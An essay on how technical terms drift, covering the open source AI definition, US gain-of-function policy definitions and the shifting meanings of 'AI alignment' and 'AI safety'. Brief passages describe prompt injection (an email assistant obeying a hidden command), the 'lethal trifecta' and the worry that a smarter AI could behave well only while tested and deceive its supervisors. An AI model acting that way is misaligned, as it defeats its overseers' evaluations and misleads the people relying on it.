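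OSI announced the ruling under the headline *Court affirms it’s false advertising to claim software is Open Source when it’s not*. But Mitchell (2022) notes in *OSI Neo4j PureThink* that the decision sets no precedent and that neither court mentioned OSI or its list of licenses. Mitchell's reading is safer. The case shows that a seller can be liable for misdescribing a license, but it leaves open whether a court would use OSI's definition of "open source".

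OSI's influence depends mostly on governments, standards bodies and companies choosing to rely on its list. A seller with no such customers can ignore OSI. In 2025 David Heinemeier Hansson of the software company 37signals argued that OSI had failed to trademark "open source" because the phrase was already widely used. There is some evidence of earlier use, since the company Caldera announced an "Open Source Code Model" in 1996. Open Path's *OSI really did initiate open source* disputes his history. Its writer had invited 37signals to use the name "Fair Source", which covers licenses that restrict competitors and often become open source later. That name would have been accurate, but nobody could make the company use it.

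### Open source AI

A language model doesn't have source code in the usual sense. Its developer writes a training program and runs it on a huge dataset, which produces a file of numbers called weights. People who have only the weights can adapt the model, but they can't rebuild it or check what data it learned from.

The Open Source Initiative began planning a definition of "open source AI" in 2023 and expected to finish in 2025. Its partners feared that the term would become generic by then, or that European regulators would define it first, so the board moved the deadline to October 2024. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system. A developer doesn't have to publish the training data, but must describe it well enough that a skilled person could build "a substantially equivalent system" from the same or similar data.

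OSI said it compromised because requiring the data would have limited the definition to models trained entirely on open data, which it expected to be a tiny niche. A hospital, for example, can't publish its patients' records. Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* (2024) reports criticism of this part of the definition. A developer could describe its data perfectly when nobody else can get anything similar, so a skilled person would know how to rebuild the model but be unable to do it.

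Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) argues that the definition is valuable mainly because it makes clear what is *not* open source AI. Meta's Llama models are a clear example. Meta called them open source and let people download the weights, but its license required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Meta also did not disclose which training data it chose, as Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* notes. Even if Meta published all the data, Llama would not meet the definition, because the license restricts who may use it.

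Meta immediately rejected OSI's definition of open-source AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024). OSI could say that Llama didn't qualify, but it had no contract with Meta and no trademark to enforce.

European regulators, whom OSI had hoped to get ahead of, now have more power than OSI to make companies take the distinction seriously. The EU's AI Act exempts some open source models from part of its paperwork, so the European Commission has to decide which ones qualify. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission said that models do not qualify if their license restricts use above a certain number of users, which is also OSI's position. From August 2026, it can fine companies that provide such models if they violate the Act.

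### Gain-of-function and its replacements

In genetics, a gain of function is a change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Scientists do this when they give harmless bacteria a gene to produce insulin. The public argument is about a much smaller group of experiments. It began in 2011 with work by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

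A rule against "gain-of-function research" would cover the insulin as well as the flu, so US officials wrote narrower terms.

The 2017 policy used the term "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to be highly virulent. It was "enhanced" if someone had increased its transmissibility or virulence. Pathogens found in nature didn't count as enhanced, however dangerous they were. Agencies could still fund research that met the definition, but only after a special review.

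The 2024 policy had two categories. Category 1 covered work on listed agents that could produce certain results and that somebody could misuse to cause serious harm. Category 2 covered "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential". It lowered the required severity to moderate disease and also counted changes that help a pathogen get past people's existing immunity. The policy never took effect as planned. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed an order the day before to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

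That order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), introduced "dangerous gain-of-function research". To be covered, research had to be capable of causing "significant societal consequences" and had to seek or achieve at least one of seven outcomes:

- making an agent or toxin more harmful
- disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
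- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people more susceptible to it
- recreating one that is extinct or eradicated

The order dropped the requirement that a pathogen be able to cause a pandemic and told agencies to suspend federal funding for covered research. It did not define "significant societal consequences", the most important phrase in its definition. On 18 June, with the phrase still unexplained, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave institutions until 30 June to review all their projects (Elliott, 2025).

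The White House science office took 441 days to finish a full policy that was due within 120. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, keeps the seven outcomes but extends them to animals and plants. It also covers research with a "substantial risk" of an unintended outcome. It supplies the missing explanation of the consequences, which must involve substantial harm to something such as public health, agriculture, the economy or national security. One example is a surge in hospital admissions that keeps the health system from working properly.

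The policy prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. "Potential" dangerous gain-of-function research can receive money if an independent review body finds that it doesn't meet the definition of the prohibited kind.

### Two experiments under four definitions

The table applies the definitions to the bird flu work and to an invented experiment in which researchers expose *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin infections, to a new antibiotic until some of the bacteria become resistant. The researchers want to know how resistance develops before doctors start prescribing the drug.

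| Definition | Making bird flu spread between mammals | Making *Staphylococcus* resistant to a new drug |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Covered if the new virus is likely to be highly virulent in people; fundable after review | Not covered |
| 2024 | Category 2; fundable after review | Not covered |
| May 2025 order | Covered; funding suspended | Unclear |
| July 2026 policy | Prohibited | Depends on the possible consequences |

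The bird flu experiment is the easier case. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), who supports the ban, also reads the new policy as prohibiting the experiment. The main change since 2017 is that such research is now prohibited instead of reviewed.

The bacteria are harder to classify. Resistance to treatment is on the order's list of outcomes, but the sentence that introduces the definition mentions only making an agent more pathogenic or more transmissible. The 2026 policy removed that sentence, so under it the experiment clearly seeks one of the seven outcomes. Whether the experiment counts as "dangerous" then depends on whether it could have significant negative consequences for society. An escaped strain might do little damage if many other drugs work against it, but could do much more if the drug it resists is the last one that works.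 Under the policy, reviewers should also weigh the benefits of research that contributes to new medicines, so two reviewers who agree about the risk could still classify the experiment differently.

The government's summary, from ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), contrasts this "single, clear standard" with the "complex and subjective" policies it replaced. The standard is single, but much of the subjectivity remains. An experiment can be prohibited if it poses a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, and it counts as having the potential for such an outcome if there is a "non-trivial likelihood" of one. The policy gives no number for either, so experts who think there is a 5% chance that an experiment will make a virus more transmissible can't tell from the text which description fits.

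### What a funder can enforce

The US government can enforce its definition far more effectively than OSI can. Researchers must follow the definition even if they think it is a bad one. They must state in writing whether their proposals meet it, and their institutions must certify the answer under penalty of law. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers. After a violation, a researcher or a whole university can lose current federal funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

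This power depends on federal money. A company that receives none is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar checks, and the policy says Congress would have to act to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy also allows purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or institution of concern.

The new name hasn't ended the argument about the research either. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's complaint that the policy defines its categories broadly and will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Two scientists made a similar case for gain-of-function research in the Baltimore Sun that August. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *Headwinds and harm*, replied that they had confused gain-of-function research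 with the dangerous kind, and challenged them to name one diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that the dangerous kind had helped develop.

The first part of his reply is a fair use of the new term, because a defense of ordinary microbiology doesn't justify making bird flu more contagious. The second part is about whether risky experiments have benefits, which a definition can't settle. The word "dangerous" also gives his side an advantage, much as "notkilleveryoneism" does for Yudkowsky's, because few scientists want to request funding for research called dangerous.

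The government's power has not kept the meaning stable either. OSI's definition has hardly changed since 1998, apart from a tenth criterion added in 2004, while federal officials have redefined risky pathogen research four times in less than ten years. The latest version is not fully in force. The 2025 suspension stays in place until the review body, due by 18 October 2026, and the guidance for institutions, due by mid-November, are both ready.

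## Why new names lose their meaning

In 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that he told people he cared about AI "alignment" rather than AI "safety". He added that "alignment" was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and that he might need a new word soon. A semantic treadmill is a cycle in which a replacement term acquires the defect of the term it replaced, so people have to replace it too.

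Most of Soares's objections to "safety" were about what the word suggests. It implies that building an AGI that doesn't kill people is the whole problem, when he wanted AI to make the long-run future go extremely well. It also implies that researchers succeed if they build an AGI that is harmless because it is useless. He thought that people who talk about safety often refuse to take any risk, even when the benefits clearly outweigh it. He wrote that researchers should ditch a label if it leads them to mistake a hard problem for an easy one.

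A word can have all these faults without changing its meaning. Soares, however, worried that the meaning of "alignment" was getting worse over time, though he didn't explain why. A commenter recommended "AGI safety" instead, and admitted that this would be a problem if the meaning of "AGI" started getting worse too, but hadn't seen much sign of that yet. People now argue about "AGI" at least as much as about "alignment".

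### The euphemism treadmill

The treadmill metaphor comes from a different problem, the replacement of polite words. Pinker (1994) described the "euphemism treadmill" in a newspaper article, *The Game of the Name*. People invent a word for something they find distasteful, their distaste spreads to the new word, and they need another. In one of his examples, "garbage collection" became "sanitation" and then "environmental services". Wiktionary's entry for *euphemism treadmill* mentions a forerunner, Sharon Henderson Taylor's "euphemism cycle" of 1974.

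Pinker concluded that "concepts, not words, are in charge". Renaming garbage collection doesn't make garbage any more pleasant, and the new name soon loses its good reputation as people come to associate it with the smell. But people still know that it refers to collecting garbage, so its meaning hasn't changed.

Something similar can happen to names for AI catastrophe. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* complains of "credulous, breathless coverage" of "AI existential risk". The essay uses the term in its normal sense, so its author evidently understands it but distrusts how people talk about the subject. A new name might get a fairer hearing from such a reader, but only until they realized it referred to the same worry. The move from "AI safety" to "AI security" after "safety" drew political opposition also fits Pinker's account, though some organizations changed their work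 along with the name.

### Semantic diffusion

The programmer and author Martin Fowler coined "semantic diffusion" in 2006 to describe what happens to words that become popular. In his definition, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Semantic Diffusion*, a person or group coins a word, "often with a pretty good definition", which then weakens as the wider community spreads the word. Fowler compared this to the game of telephone, in which each player passes on a slightly different message.

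One of Fowler's examples was "agile" software development, in which a team works in short steps and expects its plans to change. The people who named it had published a manifesto and many books and articles. According to *SemanticDiffusion*, a reader's notes on his essay, Fowler still met people who thought agile meant doing no planning.

Even a precise definition by a well-known author may not do much to preserve a term's meaning. Fowler had defined "refactoring" as a series of small changes to a program's internal structure that don't alter what it does. In a conference talk, *The State of Agile Software in 2018*, Fowler (2018) complains about people who announce on Twitter that their software will be broken for two weeks because they are refactoring it. Many people in the audience raised their hands when he asked who had heard of refactoring, but fewer did when he asked who could describe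 it accurately.

This kind of drift can remove a useful distinction. Fowler remembers "antipattern" as a word for something that seems like a good idea at first but leads to trouble later. People now often use it for any bad idea. Programmers already had plenty of ways to call an idea bad, but they have lost a short way to warn one another about bad ideas that seem good at first.

A new name can also lose its meaning quickly. Willison's example from March 2025 is "vibe coding". Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, had coined the term for letting a language model write code without reviewing the result, but people were already using it for any code that a language model had written. Willison blamed readers who hadn't got to the end of Karpathy's post. Karpathy replied that it would take some time to settle on definitions.

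Fowler thought diffusion was most likely while an idea was fashionable, and that it affected broad concepts more than specific technologies. "Alignment" was a broad concept when ChatGPT made it fashionable.

### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam argued in *Concept Creep* (2016) that psychologists had expanded six concepts related to harm (abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice) in two directions. *Horizontal* creep adds new kinds of cases, and *vertical* creep adds milder cases.

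*Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* uses bullying to explain the difference between horizontal and vertical spread. In the 1970s, researchers used the word for intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a less powerful child. Its meaning spread horizontally to include adults at work, shunning, and abuse online. It spread vertically to include acts that were unrepeated, unintentional, or directed at someone equally or more powerful. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) puts the two directions on separate scales, breadth and intensity, so researchers can measure both at once.

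Concept creep can happen even when everyone understands the original definition. A researcher who knows what "bullying" meant in the 1970s may deliberately widen it to include being shunned at work, because that can hurt as much as being shoved in a playground.

Haslam's theory is about negative concepts, so it fits "misalignment" better than "alignment", which is something people want. Suppose someone first uses "misalignment" only for an AI that tries to take over the world. Applying it to a chatbot that tells a small lie to please its user would be vertical creep. Applying it to a hiring program that unintentionally favors men would be horizontal creep, because discrimination is a different kind of harm. Anyone who learned the word from Russell would see less expansion, since his "value alignment" already covered household robots.

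### Borrowed prestige

People can also use a term because others admire it, while ignoring what earned the admiration. In the same 2018 talk, Fowler called this "faux-agile". He described a supposedly agile organization in which six programmers wrote software for four users but weren't allowed to talk to them, even though agile depends on regular conversation between developers and users. A "product owner" carried messages between the two groups, and four different people had held that job within a year.

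Someone who misheard a definition may welcome a correction, but a manager who wants to tell customers that the company is agile has no reason to accept one. In practice it is hard to tell these people apart, and Fowler's example doesn't show whether the managers knew they were misusing the word.

Which words bring prestige depends on the audience. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety and posts on LessWrong as Dan H. In a comment in *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies*, he complains that the community pays "orders of magnitude more attention" to a topic when researchers add a story about dangerous AGI as "window dressing". His example was backdoors, hidden behaviors that a particular input can trigger in a model. He had recommended studying them since about 2019 and had helped run competitions on them with thousands of participants.

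An engineer talking to customers might call an ordinary improvement "alignment" because it sounds responsible, while a researcher who wants readers on LessWrong might describe an ordinary security problem as a step toward AI takeover. Both make it harder to tell from the label what somebody is studying. A commenter defended readers who rely on the catastrophic framing, pointing out that newcomers need some way to decide what to read and that work framed this way probably is more likely to be relevant.

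### What happened to "alignment"

Semantic diffusion explains most, but not all, of what happened to "alignment". Fowler describes terms that start with a good definition, whereas "alignment" had several incompatible ones. He also blames outsiders for the change, but OpenAI's own alignment researchers helped widen the word, and their role looks more like the deliberate widening of "bullying".

Some companies have probably also borrowed the word for its prestige. This is hard to prove, because an engineer who believes that product work helps with superintelligence will use the same words as one who doesn't care.

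Of the possible explanations, the euphemism treadmill fits this case worst. OpenAI and Anthropic both recruit for teams called "Alignment", which they would probably not do if the word had become embarrassing.

### Opposite remedies

Explaining a word again won't help if people dislike the thing it refers to, because they already know what it means. *McWhorter on the Euphemism Treadmill* quotes the linguist John McWhorter calling the treadmill a healthy process. He thinks euphemisms need regular renewal because people can change their words faster than their opinions. Pinker expected names to stop changing only when attitudes changed, and wrote that we will know minorities have achieved equality when the names for them "stay put".

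Fowler gave nearly the opposite advice about diffusion. When some of his colleagues wanted to move on to "post-agile", he told them that a new word wouldn't help with the fundamental problem, so they might as well keep the old one and keep explaining what it meant. If newcomers misunderstood "agile" because it had become popular, they would misunderstand its successor once it became popular too. His colleagues would also have given up a word that clients had finally learned to respect.

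A researcher can therefore make matters worse by choosing the wrong remedy. Suppose they tell a stranger that they work on alignment. If the stranger describes the work correctly but calls it science fiction, a different name may at least keep the conversation going. If the stranger approves and asks how they make chatbots so polite, the researcher has to explain the word, and would have to explain a new one too. Soares's remark that he might need a new word is the usual response to Pinker's problem, but the problem with "alignment" was closer to Fowler's.

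Fowler's advice doesn't always work, though. *Semantic Diffusion* (2026), a programmer's note about his essay, recalls his view that the terms "object-oriented" and "patterns" had become blurred and later recovered. But the publisher Tim O'Reilly, in a quotation that Willison saved in December 2008, admitted that he seemed to have "lost the battle to define Web 2.0", by which he had meant systems that get better as more people use them. Fowler first heard complaints in about 2005 that agile was losing its way, and he was still making them himself 13 years later.

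*The Vizzini Effect*, a blog post about how technical ideas spread, says a new name can be a chance to explain an idea again. It describes DevOps, which brings together the people who write software and the people who run it, as a way to retell the story of agile to those who hadn't listened or had "heard the wrong thing". On this view, a new name can also help with diffusion if its supporters explain the idea, though they will probably have to explain it again later.

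### How a field can grow while its name becomes less informative

Suppose 100 people use a label for their research, and 95 of them study how to prevent a catastrophe. The label becomes popular and 900 more people adopt it, but only 90 of them work on prevention.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the label | 100 | 1,000 |
| Those who study catastrophe | 95 | 95 + 90 = 185 |
| Chance that a user of the label studies catastrophe | 95% | 185 / 1,000 = 18.5% |

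A listener now learns much less from the label. A student who wanted to meet someone working on catastrophic risk could once have asked almost anyone in the field, and would now have to ask five or six people on average. Yet nearly twice as many people now work on catastrophic risk. Their share of the field can fall while their number grows, because the share also depends on how many other people join. Their number would have fallen only if more than 90 of the original 95 had left, perhaps for better-paid work on products.

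The second situation may be better for someone who mainly wants the work done, depending partly on whether funders allocate money by label. If a foundation divides $10 million equally among everyone who uses the label, the catastrophe researchers get $9.5 million before the expansion and $1.85 million after it. They would get as much as before only if the newcomers helped raise the total to about $51 million. A foundation can avoid this problem by reading the proposals instead of trusting the label.

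Renaming has a drawback in this example too. Suppose the original 95 leave and adopt a new name. Everyone who uses the new name studies catastrophe, but only 90 of the 905 people who still use the old one do, or about 10%. The departure makes the old name even less informative and separates the 95 from the 90 newcomers most likely to want to work with them.

The example shows why a falling percentage is poor evidence that a field is in decline. It doesn't show that popularity brought in those 90 people, who might have come under any name. The percentage may also have started high because few people had heard of the label. In *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, the person asking had heard only members of the rationality community, the group around LessWrong, call "alignment" the preferred term.

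### Hendrycks's argument about mainstream words

In a 2023 LessWrong thread about Krueger's note on terminology, Hendrycks argued that anyone who wants a mainstream word that reliably refers to catastrophic risk will "need to make catastrophic risk ideas mainstream". Until then, he added, they should expect the word either to be watered down for some time or not to catch on.

Hendrycks was answering a complaint that "AI safety" in practice often meant self-driving cars. He thought this was out of date, because researchers at leading labs now rarely worked on cars. He didn't think the association had been very harmful either, since making a car extremely reliable was useful practice for making other AI reliable. He added that, like the car researchers, people in industry who said "alignment" weren't talking about existential risk. They meant making a model more knowledgeable or better at satisfying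 its users, which they sometimes "dressed up as 'human values'".

He reasons that a word becomes mainstream when many people start using it. If most of them never think about catastrophe, they will use the word for something they do think about, and later arrivals will learn that meaning from them. A new word would lose its meaning the same way, because it doesn't change what most people think about.

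"AI safety" and "alignment" both fit this pattern. So do the names that stayed precise but had few users, such as Critch and Krueger's "prepotent AI" and the deliberately ugly "AI notkilleveryoneism". But the argument is hard to test, partly because Hendrycks didn't say how long "some time" was. Part of the argument is also true by definition. If millions of people reliably used a word for AI catastrophe, they would have to know what it meant, and in that sense the idea would already be mainstream.

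A name can probably keep its meaning even if most people don't believe in the danger it describes. People who don't believe in ghosts still use the word "ghost" correctly, and The Gradient's essay uses "existential risk" in the normal sense while criticizing how people discuss it. So it may be enough for people to understand the idea, which is easier to achieve than persuading them that the danger is real.

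However, making an idea well known may not be enough. *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* credits LessWrong and the wider AI risk community with a huge role in bringing the idea of AI risk into the mainstream, then says that people can't agree on what "alignment" means. This is compatible with what Hendrycks wrote, since he called a mainstream idea necessary but did not claim it was sufficient.

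Words can also narrow again. *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized* notes that a concept can drop its milder cases, which would be "deflation or contraction" under Haslam's definition. Krueger observes that "AI safety" is once more shorthand for existential safety. This suggests a partial contraction, since the broad sense also survives. The change came after the idea of AI catastrophe had become much better known, as Hendrycks would have predicted.

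Krueger replied to Hendrycks that even "catastrophic risk" could be watered down until people used it for accidents that kill dozens instead of millions or billions, which would be vertical creep. He thought "existential risk" was a safer choice, though it could be watered down too. In a separate forum discussion, one commenter objected that Anthropic already used "catastrophic" to avoid mentioning extinction or disempowerment. Another thought the word needed at least "global" in front of it.

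### Possible exceptions

"Open source" has kept a fairly precise meaning even though it is mainstream. The Open Source Initiative checks how people use the term, but no similar organization does this for any name for AI catastrophe.

Another possible exception depends on the name itself. In an online discussion, Willison said that the real definition of a new term is usually "the first guess people have when they hear it". He had coined "prompt injection" for attacks on software that mixes trusted instructions with untrusted text. For example, an assistant that summarizes email might obey a command hidden in a message. He took the name from SQL injection, a similar attack on databases. People who had never heard of SQL injection assumed that "prompt injection" meant typing a bad prompt into a model, which is a different problem.

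Willison therefore gave his next term, the "lethal trifecta", a name whose meaning nobody could guess. It refers to an AI system that has access to private data, reads untrusted material and can send information out. People who hear the name can tell that three things are dangerous together, but have to look up what they are. He thought this had worked better so far. The term is much younger than "alignment", though, and people who build AI agents have a practical reason to look it up. A politician who hears an obscure name for AI catastrophe may ignore it.

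His rule about first guesses also helps explain the history of names for AI catastrophe. Most people who hear "AI safety" will think of accidents, and most who hear "AI alignment" will think of getting AI to do what people want. The meanings of both terms shifted toward those guesses. The meaning of "extinction" is less likely to shift because almost everyone guesses it correctly. The word was already mainstream and had a settled meaning before anyone applied it to AI, so it avoids Hendrycks's problem, but it names a danger rather than a field of research.

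### Popularity and precision

The post *Branding* argues for the name "AGI safety" because engineers, politicians, officials and military leaders like the word "safety" and know roughly what it involves, while "alignment" means nothing to them when they first hear it. The broader name also includes useful work that isn't exactly alignment, such as confining an AI, limiting it to one task or forecasting how the technology will develop.

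Soares's objections to "safety" are still reasonable, because a politician who nods at the word may be imagining a harmless and useless machine. His objections and *Branding* concern different audiences, though. A vague goal can mislead a researcher choosing what to work on, but a minister with ten minutes for the subject probably needs a familiar word more than an exact one, and can learn the details from advisers.

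People can use a popular name for the field and still describe their own work exactly. Krueger suggested this in the 2023 thread, where he wanted researchers to say what kind of technical work they were doing and argue openly about whether it made existential catastrophe less likely. In a grant application, "we test whether models hide their goals from evaluators" is clear whatever happens to the word "alignment". But descriptions like this are longer, so people will still want a short name.

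## Testing whether a new name clarifies a dispute

A new name can settle a disagreement only if the disagreement is about words. Suppose two people agree about what an AI system does and what it is likely to do next, but disagree about whether to call it "aligned". A second word lets each of them say what they mean, and they can stop arguing. If they instead expect the system to do different things, a new name won't settle their disagreement. The philosopher David Chalmers has a method for telling these two kinds of disagreement apart.

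### Barring the disputed word

*Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers 2011) begins with a story from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always facing him and keeping the trunk between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel were, so distinguishing the two meanings settles the dispute.

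Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when the parties disagree about what some term means and their apparent disagreement about the world arises wholly from that. His *method of elimination* has three steps:

1. Bar the suspect word, along with its obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the parties still disagree about, and that is part of what they were arguing about before.
3. If they find one, argue about that sentence instead. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal.

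People who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can drop the word and still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim. But if people stop using the word "planet" in a dispute about whether Pluto is one, they may have nothing left to disagree about, since they accept the same facts about Pluto's size and orbit.

The same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a real one between another. Agreement can also be merely verbal. Two people may both say that "alignment is going well" when one means that chatbots follow instructions and the other means that future AI won't seize power.

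Yudkowsky has recommended a similar exercise to readers of LessWrong. He wanted them to describe what they could observe and how it worked, and warned them not to just invent a replacement word.

### Whether instruction tuning is alignment research

Suppose an engineer says that instruction tuning is alignment research, and someone who works on preventing extinction says it isn't. If they can't use the word "alignment", they can still agree that tuning made GPT-3 much easier to use and that the untuned model could already do many of the same tasks.

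If the engineer doesn't expect this work to help with superintelligence, and the other researcher doesn't object to useful chatbots, then they don't disagree. They were arguing only about what "alignment" means, and a separate name such as "AI existential safety" would have prevented the argument.

But the engineer may believe that the lessons from tuning will carry over to AI that nobody could stop, while the other researcher may think tuning mainly helps companies sell more capable products sooner. They then disagree about whether tuning makes an AI catastrophe more or less likely. A new name won't help, because the engineer can sincerely call tuning existential safety research too.

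They may also disagree about what tuning does to a model. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* describes GPT-3 as learning to act as if it "wanted" to follow instructions, and the quotation marks leave open whether anything like wanting was involved. Researchers would have to study the model to find out.

Sometimes people have good reason to argue about the word itself, as Chalmers says they do with contracts and laws. If a foundation has promised $10 million for "alignment research", the engineer and the other researcher can agree about every fact and still care a lot about who qualifies. Chalmers borrows Peirce's phrase "the ethics of terminology" for the question of what words ought to mean. He points out that some words are partly honorifics that attract people to whatever they name, so it can matter which subject the word is used for.

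### Essentially contested concepts

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, described disputes that continue even after everyone has noticed that they use a word differently. One of his examples is "democracy". For some people it means mainly that a majority can choose and remove the government. Others put more weight on every citizen's equal chance to hold office, or on continuous participation in political life. Listing these meanings doesn't end the dispute, because each side thinks its own is the most important and can give reasons for it.

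Gallie gives the example of an invented sport, a kind of bowling without scores or judges. One team specializes in speed, another in direction, and others in height or spin. Each team's supporters call it "the champions", meaning that it plays best. They could agree to call one team "the fastest" and another "the most accurate", but this wouldn't satisfy anyone, because they are arguing about what good play is.

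Gallie's essentially contested concepts are all words of praise for something complicated, whose parts people can rank in different orders. What counts as an achievement changes unpredictably with circumstances, and each side knows that others reject its use of the word.

These features alone don't distinguish a contested concept from a muddle in which people use one word for unrelated things, so Gallie added two conditions. Everyone must accept the authority of a common original, and it must be plausible that competition between the rival uses helps people develop what was good in that original. For democracy, the original is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality.

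"Alignment" has most of the features on the first list but probably lacks a shared original example. Russell, MIRI and Bostrom defined different things, and nobody had built an aligned superintelligence for later researchers to imitate. It looks more like one name for several concepts, which better names could separate. "Values" in "value alignment" is much closer to the kind of concept Gallie had in mind.

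### Whether an obedient model is aligned

Suppose a city's housing office tells a model to offer vacant apartments first to people who have worked in the city longest, and the model does exactly this. An official calls the model aligned, but a tenants' advocate says it isn't, because the families in greatest need are still waiting.

For such cases, Chalmers has a version of his method that numbers each meaning. Here, "aligned₁" can mean that the model is trying to do what its operator wants, and "aligned₂" that it does what it morally ought to do. Both people accept that the model is aligned₁. If the official never meant to claim more, that part of the dispute was verbal, and using the term "intent alignment" removes it.

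They still disagree about who should get the apartments. Gallie described two popular ideas of social justice that match their positions fairly well. One is that people should receive what they have earned, and the other is that people should cooperate to give everyone who takes part a worthwhile life. If they bar "just", "fair" and "ought" as well, they eventually can't state their disagreement. Chalmers thinks they have then reached *bedrock*, a concept so basic that no simpler words can express what is at issue, and he doesn't conclude that moral disputes are verbal.

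Chalmers and Gallie would therefore both expect this argument to continue whatever terms people used. Chalmers would usually drop the contested word and ask what people want to use the concept for, while Gallie thought that competing for the word could be worthwhile. Someone who realizes that rival uses won't disappear may start to treat them as useful criticism and argue better. Gallie admitted that the same person might instead give up on argument and try to eliminate their opponents.

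Part of the remaining disagreement in the housing case is factual. The official may believe that a model that overrides its instructions on moral grounds is more dangerous than one that obeys, and the advocate may doubt it. They could test this by comparing how the two kinds of model behave. The results wouldn't settle whether need matters more than years of work, but could change their minds about whether a model should act on its own answer to that question.

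### Explication and the word "confirm"

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method of *explication* replaces a vague concept with a more exact one for a particular purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* lists his four criteria: the new concept should be exact, similar enough to the old one, fruitful in research, and as simple as the other three allow. The new concept doesn't have to cover all the same cases as the old one. For example, biologists found it useful to stop classifying whales as fish, although the everyday word had included them.

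Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept doesn't solve a philosophical problem but changes the subject. Carnap replied that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is vague. Strawson's objection also applies to Critch and Krueger's term "prepotent AI", because learning whether anyone could stop AI doesn't tell us whether it will become smarter than people. Critch and Krueger could reply that whether anyone could stop it is the question that matters for human survival, and that this question is easier to make precise.

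Carnap's own work on the word "confirm" is useful in arguments about superintelligence. He separated two meanings:

- Evidence *absolutely* confirms a hypothesis if the hypothesis, given the evidence, is more probable than some chosen threshold.
- Evidence *incrementally* confirms a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more probable than it was before.

Suppose an experiment raises the probability that current training methods will work on a superintelligence from 10% to 20%. One researcher says the experiment confirms that the methods will work, and another denies it. The first is right in the incremental sense of "confirms", which requires only that the probability rise. The second is right in the absolute sense, which requires the probability to pass a threshold, here 50%. They may agree on both percentages and disagree only about what "confirms" means.

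### Whether current methods will work on superintelligence

Other words in this dispute are also ambiguous, so two researchers with identical expectations could easily give opposite answers. "Current methods" might mean training on human ratings alone, or might include AI assistants that help people judge. "Work" might mean that the AI usually does what people ask, or that it never tries to take control. Some people now call a system superintelligent even if it is superhuman only at medicine.

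Once the people in a dispute agree on what the names mean, most of the dispute remains. They can ask whether an AI trained with human ratings, and much better than people at almost everything, would deceive its supervisors when it could get away with it. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* gives two reasons to worry. A smarter AI may be able to behave well only while it is being tested. Companies also plan to have AI build smarter AI, so the eventual superintelligence might work completely differently from today's models and need different methods. Someone more optimistic could accept both points and still expect people to find and fix each generation's problems before building the next.

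The two sides need evidence, and some of it concerns systems that don't exist yet. Calling a method "scalable" doesn't supply it.

### Krueger's five confusions

Krueger's second post ends by listing five confusions that he blames on the word "alignment". Better terms would help with most of them but would not completely resolve any.

| Confusion | What better words can do | What still needs evidence or a decision |
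|---|---|---|
| Treating alignment and assurance as the same thing | Separate having the right goals from being able to show it | Whether anyone can show it |
| Calling a model "aligned" without saying how aligned | Replace a yes or no with a comparison or a number | How rare failures have to be |
| Confusing tools that behave as intended with agents people could trust to run everything | Name the two goals separately | How close an agent's values must be to people's own |
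| Suggesting that current methods will scale to superintelligence | Very little | Whether they will |
| Assuming that solving technical alignment prevents catastrophe | Name the two goals separately | How likely a catastrophe is even with aligned AI |

The second confusion suits Carnap's approach. He noticed that scientific concepts often develop from a category such as "warm" to a comparison such as "warmer than", and then to a measurement such as 25 degrees Celsius. A model that follows 99.9% of its instructions fails to follow 1,000 in every million. That might be good enough for a translation app but disastrous for a system that runs a power grid. The number makes the claim clearer, but people still have to decide how much risk to accept.

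On the third confusion, Krueger's own wording shows that even a narrow term is hard to keep stable. In 2023 he wanted "alignment" to refer to getting AI systems to *try* to do what people want. In the 2026 post he still says that alignment is only about what the AI wants, but a few paragraphs later he explains "intent alignment" as the AI behaving as intended, which also requires the AI to be competent. Krueger has spent years on these distinctions and still slips between the two meanings, so a busy reader probably will too.

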